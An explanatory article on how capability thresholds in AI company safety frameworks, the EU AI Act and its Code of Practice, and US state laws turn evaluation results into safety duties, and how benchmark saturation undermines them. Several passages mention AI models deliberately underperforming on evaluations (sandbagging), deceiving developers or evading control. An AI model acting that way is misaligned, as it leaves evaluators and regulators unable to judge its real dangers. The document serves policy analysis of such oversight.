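# How capability evaluations trigger extra safety requirements, and how benchmark saturation undermines them

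## How a test result becomes a safety duty

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. Some are multiple-choice exams that a computer marks in minutes. In others, experts probe the model for days, or testers give it to volunteers and measure how much better they do at a task. For years the results mattered mainly to researchers comparing models and to companies advertising them. Since 2023, AI developers and then lawmakers have attached safety duties to the results. Once a model can do certain dangerous things, its developer must meet extra requirements, such as stronger filters against misuse, tighter protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run), reports to a regulator, or limits on who may use it.

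A developer usually writes these rules into a safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds (stated levels of ability) to safeguards. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. This approach is appealing because people who disagree about how dangerous future models will be can still agree on what to do if one acquires a given ability. But it depends heavily on tests, and many tests reach saturation, the point at which top models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer reliably distinguishes between them.

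### From score to duty

All these rules work the same way. A test score supports a claim about what the model can do, someone compares that claim with a threshold, and crossing the threshold triggers a safety duty.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, includes a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, with medical professionals' results for comparison. If a model matches the professionals, its score is evidence that it could supply practical know-how that novices lack. This is relevant to OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological threats. The threshold is reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.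 If OpenAI concludes that a model has reached High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before it deploys the model. A higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt development until it has specified them.

Each link can fail separately. The link between score and claim depends on validity, the degree to which the score supports the conclusions people draw from it. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data (contamination). It may score badly because it refused to answer, or because the testers did too little elicitation, which means using good prompts, tools, extra training and enough computing power to get the model's best performance.

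The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's first assessment of risk used a fixed 2023 baseline. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft asked what a model adds to the tools people already have, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Against this moving baseline, a model no more dangerous than its rivals adds no risk, so a series of small steps can add up to a large danger without any developer reaching a threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it, but may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

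The last step from test result to safety duty requires a separate judgement. The Frontier Model Forum found that most frameworks use two thresholds in sequence. The first concerns whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and the second whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is safe enough to deploy or train further. A capability test can show at most whether the model has crossed the first threshold.

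### Four kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known one is in the EU AI Act, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can measure training compute easily and outsiders can check it, which isn't true of the alternatives. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives several reasons. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, transfers ability with little compute, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

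Training thresholds also leave out the computing done while a model answers questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that enough of this computing might raise a model below a threshold to the level of models above it, although many current techniques plateau. One possible fix is a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP plus a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long computation at the time of use. According to the paper, this would make the rules more complex and less clear-cut. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts split over what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Compute can still be useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine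 more closely.

A capability threshold describes the dangerous ability itself. Anthropic's "CBRN-3", in the version of its policy that METR examined, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), described this as the most common type of threshold and as a compromise, because it is closer to the actual hazard than compute and easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. A capability threshold can miss how people will use a system after release. "Significantly" is also imprecise, so two honest assessors can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed the threshold.

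Thresholds of expected harm directly address what matters, which is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Google DeepMind's first CBRN level comes close to this. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough uplift (how much better they do with the model than with the other resources they have) to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind calls it a capability level, but applying it requires some estimate of harm. Such estimates are poor for AI, which lacks the long failure records that let aviation regulators set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed also worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay under such a threshold.

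The simplest trigger is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Magic, a company building AI for programming, chose a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. If a Magic model exceeded 50% on it at the end of a training run, the company promised to add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. This threshold is unambiguous, and the test is cheap to run. But the score is only a proxy for danger, because solving programming problems is not itself dangerous, and a fixed threshold soon stops separating unusual models from ordinary ones.

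Some numerical triggers measure a model's safeguards rather than its ability. Elon Musk's company xAI set a limit for deployment that required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. A model able to answer all of them could still meet that limit by refusing.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a dangerous capability means showing that a model lacks it, while ruling it in means showing directly that the model has it. These need different tests because an easy test usually covers something necessary for the dangerous task but far from sufficient. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, but a model that answers them all may still be no help with that work.

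Developers therefore tend to start with inexpensive tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins with a relative assessment. If the new model does consistently worse on benchmarks than an older one that was safe enough to release, the evaluation can stop there, often within days. The policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, includes a similar presumption that its model is under the threshold if it scores below an outside model that evaluators have definitively placed under it. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies well behind the leaders, also uses only inexpensive tests while a model's general ability stays below a set level.

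If the comparison leaves concerns, evaluators run a bottleneck assessment, which tests whether the model can do a specific task that experts regard as a barrier to serious harm. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks. A model that clears every barrier anyone can identify may go on to a threat simulation. For instance, novices might attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with and without the model. These trials come closest to showing that a model has a dangerous capability, but they are too expensive to run on every model. Similarly, under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

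Low scores can also mislead, because the model may have refused or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or an attacker may combine two models that each fail alone. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution even with negative results from realistic simulations, which can reflect too few participants or an awkward design.

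An example with invented numbers shows how much a low score on an easy test can reduce the chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so that before any test a given model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If 2% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones score low, the low scorers are 2 dangerous models and 540 harmless ones. The chance that a low scorer is dangerous is then 2 in 542, or about 0.4%, which is more than 25 times lower than before the test.

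Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and models improve until 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones score high. That gives 95 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones with high scores, so a high-scoring model has a 95 in 905 chance of being dangerous, or about 10.5%. The chance was 10% before the test, so a high score adds almost no information.

The table adds the results left over, and a hard test that 60% of dangerous models pass and only 2% of harmless ones do.

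| Test and result (illustrative) | Dangerous models, of 100 | Harmless models, of 900 | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, low score | 2 | 540 | 0.4% |
| Easy test, high score | 98 | 360 | 21% |
| Easy test after saturation, low score | 5 | 90 | 5% |
| Easy test after saturation, high score | 95 | 810 | 10.5% |
| Hard test, fail | 40 | 882 | 4% |
| Hard test, pass | 60 | 18 | 77% |

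Even before saturation, a high score on the easy test raised the chance that a model was dangerous only from 10% to 21%. The test was useful because of its low scores, which saturation makes both rarer (95 models instead of 542) and less informative. Passing the hard test is strong evidence of danger, but failing it is about ten times less reassuring than a low score on the easy test was before saturation. In practice, the starting figure of 10% would also rise, because the stronger models that saturate a test are more likely to be dangerous.

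### Safety margins

A safety margin lets a developer act before a model acquires a dangerous ability. It is the distance between the test result that prompts action and the capability thought dangerous. The margin allows for measurement error, progress between tests, and better elicitation, since users often find ways to get more out of a model in the months after its release. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for improved elicitation techniques or giving each assessment an expiry date.

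Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic routinely tested its models to check that they were "sufficiently far below" its thresholds. It had to run a full assessment whenever a model had become notably more capable than the last one to undergo it. A model counted as notably more capable after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because, as it admitted, it had no metric for those gains.

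In the calculation above, a wider margin means counting fewer scores as low, so fewer dangerous models get clearance, but fewer harmless ones do too. Models that are not cleared go on to slower tests, or to safeguards they may not need. Saturation is harder to deal with. If the ceiling of a test lies below the dangerous level of ability, a model at the ceiling might be just short of the threshold or well past it, and its score would be the same in both cases.

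### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Governments soon took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai.

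Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models came to them, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could choose the kind of threshold, such as one based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the deployment setting, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached it. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

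By December 2025 twenty companies had signed, and METR counted twelve published policies. All twelve included commitments to deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine contained capability thresholds, while the other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had safeguards but did not state what level of ability would trigger them. Nine policies gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

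Seven of the nine companies with capability thresholds committed to full elicitation. The two that did not, Magic and xAI, are also the two that METR singles out for relying on benchmark scores. Elicitation matters a great deal when a score alone triggers the safety requirements, because a weak effort to draw out a model's abilities can keep its score below the threshold.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and could change them. Anthropic has changed its thresholds since METR's count. METR's running index, *Published company policies*, lists Anthropic's framework at version 3.1.

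## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own thresholds. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets a single legal threshold for every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can competently do many different tasks. The company that puts the model on the market under its own name is its "provider". All providers must document their models and respect copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a much smaller group, must also test those models for dangers and reduce any they find.

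### High-impact capabilities and the 10²⁵ presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk category. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which evaluators must establish with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

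The EU definition is a relative standard, so the line moves whenever the leading models improve. Company frameworks instead describe a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and whether a model has that ability doesn't depend on other companies' models. Read literally, the EU definition could let a model drop out of the category because its rivals had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous. The moving baselines that the Frontier Model Forum associates with "risk creep" have a similar weakness.

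Showing that a model matches the frontier is hard, so the Act includes a shortcut. It presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The count includes pre-training (the long first phase, on huge amounts of text), fine-tuning, and the work of generating synthetic training data. A common estimate for pre-training is:

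training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers choose both figures before training starts, so they usually know in advance whether the model will exceed the threshold.

The drafters meant 10²⁵ as an "initial threshold". The Commission, the EU's executive, must amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, and can add benchmarks and other indicators without going back to the legislature. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original number.

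### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says this deadline can fall before training has finished.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can argue, for example, that the model is less advanced than the leading models despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while waiting risks being in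 breach.

The second route is designation. The Commission can place a model in the category on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model on the first route. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
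- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
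- the number of registered end-users

Benchmarks are one item in this list, alongside measures of size and popularity. A middling model with many business customers could therefore qualify because of its impact. In a set of answers about AI agents, the European Commission added that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so it can act on a model whose danger comes from its use of software and web access. A provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

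A provider has to act by a deadline once its model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, but designation depends on officials or scientists noticing a model and making the case for designating it.

Companies that modify someone else's model mostly stay outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically uses far less, so a company could make a model considerably better at something dangerous without becoming its provider.

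### What Article 55 requires

Once a model is in the category, its provider has four duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties also apply to open-source models.

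These duties apply to every model in the category, even one that proves harmless in every test. The Act therefore uses its trigger differently from a company framework. A provider whose model meets the trigger must look for dangerous capabilities, but the Act does not list any capabilities that would require the provider to hold the model back. The decision about how much risk is acceptable comes later, through the Code of Practice.

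### The Safety and Security chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's request. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

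For each of them, the developer has to define risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The last condition guards against a framework whose highest threshold the developer's model has already passed. But developers still write the tiers, so two signatories can set different thresholds.

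The developer then compares its test results with the tiers and applies a safety margin. The margin must allow for later progress and weak elicitation, as in company frameworks, and also for people getting around safeguards. The Code gives no formula for the size of the margin. METR (2025), in a model framework built around the Code, ties the margin to uncertainty, which implies that a developer with weak tests should act earlier.

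Evaluations have to meet scientific standards, which the model framework divides into internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. METR also lists state-of-the-art elicitation and open-ended testing for behaviour nobody thought to look for. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless they cannot find a qualified one or the model is eligible for lighter treatment. They send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report due before the model goes on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines for reporting incidents of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

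The lighter treatment applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged safe. The new model must introduce no materially different risk scenario, and its scores on light-weight benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must also know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would raise the risk. If a model qualifies, its developer can skip external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

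This sensibly avoids testing every minor update from scratch, but it is also where saturation could do the most damage. Once a benchmark is saturated, a far more capable model can score the same as the reference model and pass the comparison. Only the other two conditions could then disqualify it, and both rely on the developer's own knowledge of its model. The chapter does call for benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should exclude saturated ones if the AI Office enforces this.

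### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with the Code and with California's law on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The new framework covers severe harms, including a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses.

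Cyber and CBRN risks each have three tiers. A model in the lowest cyber tier offers roughly what an attacker could find in public sources, or technical help with known methods. A model in the second tier removes the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from attacking on a large scale. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a single high-level goal. The second CBRN tier closely follows the wording of OpenAI's existing "High" threshold, including its 2021 baseline. Signing the Code seems to have given OpenAI's thresholds legal weight without changing them much.

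To decide which tier a model has reached, OpenAI first runs a set of scalable evaluations. For each of these proxies, it sets in advance a level of performance that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Some of them can rule out a higher tier, but OpenAI notes that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". It then considers further evidence, such as probing by human experts and more expensive third-party tests, and makes a "holistic judgment". Its main example of a safety margin is that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were.

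The framework doesn't state the performance levels or name the tests, so an outsider can't use it to check which tier a given model belongs in. The tiers also use terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "meaningful", which are hard to reconcile with the requirement that tiers be measurable. OpenAI may well measure them in practice, but a reader would have to look for evidence of this in the reports on individual models.

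The other two risks are covered less thoroughly. The loss-of-control tiers are exploratory except where they concern AI improving itself, and harmful manipulation has no worked-out tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release deals with influence operations better than testing it beforehand. That may be right, since the harm depends heavily on who uses the model and how widely, but it leaves one of the Code's four named risks without a capability threshold.

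For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe. Its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

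### Signatories, enforcement and standards

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. A company that refuses must still show the European Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means, and the Commission has a procedure for non-signatories to report how they intend to do so.

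The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only enforce them from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists its powers: to request information, demand access to a model for its own evaluations, require mitigation measures, fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission intends to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if those are not enough. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

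The Code was meant to be temporary. Article 55 allows providers to rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. No such standard appears to exist yet for general-purpose models. Work on standards for the Act's separate rules on "high-risk" AI systems, in areas such as employment and medical devices, has run so late that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as a reason for amending the law. For now, the Code and whatever the AI Office accepts in its dialogues determine whether an evaluation is good enough.

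### What public benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the Code is covered by benchmarks that companies already report. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and picked five widely used benchmarks with some bearing on safety. They added the newer Humanity's Last Exam to see whether recent expert-written questions did better. They counted 194,955 questions across the six benchmarks, which range from academic and professional exams to tests of social bias.

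The researchers then used a language model to label every question with whichever of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities it tests. Propensities are things a model tends to do, as opposed to things it can do. To choose the labeller, they compared three models' labels with human experts' labels on 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

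On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could fall into more than one category. Few questions tested dangerous capabilities. The whole collection had 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on CBRN capabilities and 5 on autonomy, and none on whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research.

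Prandi and colleagues also grouped the items under the Code's four risks, using their own judgement, because the Code has no official mapping.

| Risk named in the Code | Labels counted | As share of all questions | What the count consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Mostly hallucination and social bias |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Mostly general harmfulness and lawlessness; 17 on CBRN itself |
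| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Mostly lawlessness; 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 813 on misalignment, mostly ethical theory from philosophy exams |

Even the high figure for manipulation is doubtful. It is a sum of labels, so some questions count more than once, and most of it comes from treating wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations. A wrong answer in a history exam is very weak evidence of whether a model could run an influence campaign. OpenAI also has no developed tiers for manipulation, even though it is by far the best-covered risk on paper.

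The raw totals should also be read with caution. The benchmark MMLU accounts for 115,700 of the questions, but the test that companies report has only about 14,000. The rest is mostly auxiliary training material, and leaving it out would shrink the totals but not change the counts that are already zero. The labeller was also checked less well on rare items than the kappa scores imply, because a sample of 597 would most likely include none of the 17 CBRN questions. Prandi and colleagues reply that gaps this wide would remain even with a fair amount of labelling error, which seems reasonable for a collection of mostly exam questions and bias tests.

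The choice of benchmarks limits the conclusion more. The study left out coding tests and the private evaluations that companies commission from outside testers. It also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although its own survey found them in the reports of OpenAI and Anthropic. The results support only the claim that the standard public benchmarks cannot by themselves provide the evidence the Code requires. They don't show that companies lack other evidence. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge the private testing, but argue that it does little for public accountability while it stays outside any standard framework.

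### Compute as a first filter

Article 51 mentions benchmarks, Annex XIII lists them, and the Code uses them to decide which models get lighter treatment. But the initial classification depends mostly on training compute, which doesn't have the same faults. Compute has no ceiling, leaked answers can't inflate it, and a developer can't lower it by training a model to refuse questions. If the compute threshold captures a harmless model, the provider can contest the classification or do some testing that proves unnecessary.

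This reply is convincing as long as compute remains the main trigger, but the Commission must supplement compute with benchmarks when necessary. In a study for the Commission's research centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) have already suggested combining scores from several general benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming). They weight each benchmark using principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. Regulators would then compare a model's combined score with that of a reference model they choose. The study recommends updating the method every six months and taking measures against companies that underperform on purpose.

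Six months is a sensible interval, because such a measure loses accuracy as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple theoretical model:

score = true quality + systematic bias + random error ÷ validity

Contamination raises the bias. Validity depends on how many questions are close in difficulty to what the best models can do, since questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong don't help tell models apart. The variance of the random part is proportional to 1 ÷ validity², so halving validity quadruples it. The formula is a way of reasoning about the problem and not a measurement, but it fits the EU's definition closely. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the frontier, which is where an ageing benchmark has the fewest useful questions left.

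At the classification stage, saturation brings too many models into the category. Suppose a leading model scores 96% on a saturated test and a much weaker one scores 95%, while on a harder test they would score 60% and 25% (the numbers are invented). The saturated test makes the weaker model look like a match for the leader, so it would enter the category, and its provider would struggle to prove that it didn't belong. This burdens providers but isn't dangerous. Under the "similarly safe" exemption, the same near-tie counts in a model's favour, and an error there is dangerous. The "first filter" reply is therefore a good defence of Article 51, but it doesn't justify a later decision to excuse a model from scrutiny because of its benchmark scores.

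Training thresholds can also miss models that matter, because they leave out the computing a model does at run time, for instance when it tries a problem many times and the developer keeps the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU threshold does not address run-time computing. In its illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing at run time. The first model would be ten times over the EU threshold and the second ten times under it. These figures are not measured values, and the trade-off between training and run-time computing surely varies by task, because repeated attempts help most where someone can check the answers. Ansari still regards training thresholds as useful for a first screening.

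The Act closes part of this gap. If a developer runs one model to generate training data for another, that computing counts towards the second model's total. Run-time computing for users does not count, but a model that reaches the frontier that way could still have high-impact capabilities under the definition in Recital 111. The duty to notify applies to those capabilities however the model gained them, but the provider would have no numerical threshold for when to report. The Commission would have to rely on the provider's honesty, an alert from the scientific panel, or its own evaluations of models that had never crossed the compute threshold.

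## California, New York and other laws outside the EU

The US Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, but three states have. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, training compute and company revenue determine which developers have the full set of duties. Those developers must write, publish and follow their own capability thresholds. Illinois has since enacted a similar law that also requires outside evaluation.

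California and New York set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike the EU, they do not let a developer contest its classification or let officials designate a model below the threshold, so setting the threshold correctly matters more than it does in the EU.

### Compute and revenue as a filter

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year,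 it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the law's duties apply to it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. They replaced an earlier definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also removed a clause on distilled models.

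Both laws add up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does. The EU's rules also count the compute that another model uses to generate synthetic training data, which the two laws do not mention, so the same model could have a higher total in Europe than in California.

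### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights. Neither California nor New York specifies what level of capability counts as dangerous. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no specific standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

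The main change from the voluntary Seoul commitments is that a company now breaks the law if it violates its own framework. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold first and justify the change afterwards. Companies with precise thresholds also take on more legal risk than those with vague ones, which seems a poor incentive.

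The thresholds must address "catastrophic risk", which both states define in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
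- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item is narrower than many company thresholds. A model that greatly helps a human hacker who directs it throughout may not meet it. But the definition handles the "risk creep" problem well. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from public sources other than foundation models. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers.

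| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
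| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Crossing a capability threshold is not in itself a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The state would normally learn about a new dangerous capability from summaries of developers' risk assessments instead. Large developers must publish these summaries when they release a frontier model, and by default they also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of risks from using their models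 internally.

The penalties are small and apply only to large frontier developers. A company that barely meets the revenue test could pay $1 million for a violation, or 0.2% of its revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for the same company. New York's registration rule may have more force. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

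### Illinois and the return of outside evaluation

Illinois SB 315 defines a frontier model the same way as the California and New York laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as enacted. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring developers to have third parties evaluate their models. California and New York both dropped this requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York's removed it after fierce opposition. Both states now only ask companies to describe what use they make of outside evaluators.

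This difference matters because the other two laws let the same company set a threshold, choose the test and interpret the result. An outside evaluator could notice weak elicitation or a saturated test, but would help less if the threshold were too vague to apply.

California may now go further than Illinois. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that would replace much of SB 53's approach, though they need legislation to become binding. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a model's shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CSIS had found, in an analysis covering the period to June, that mandatory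 shutdown powers had lost support among legislators.

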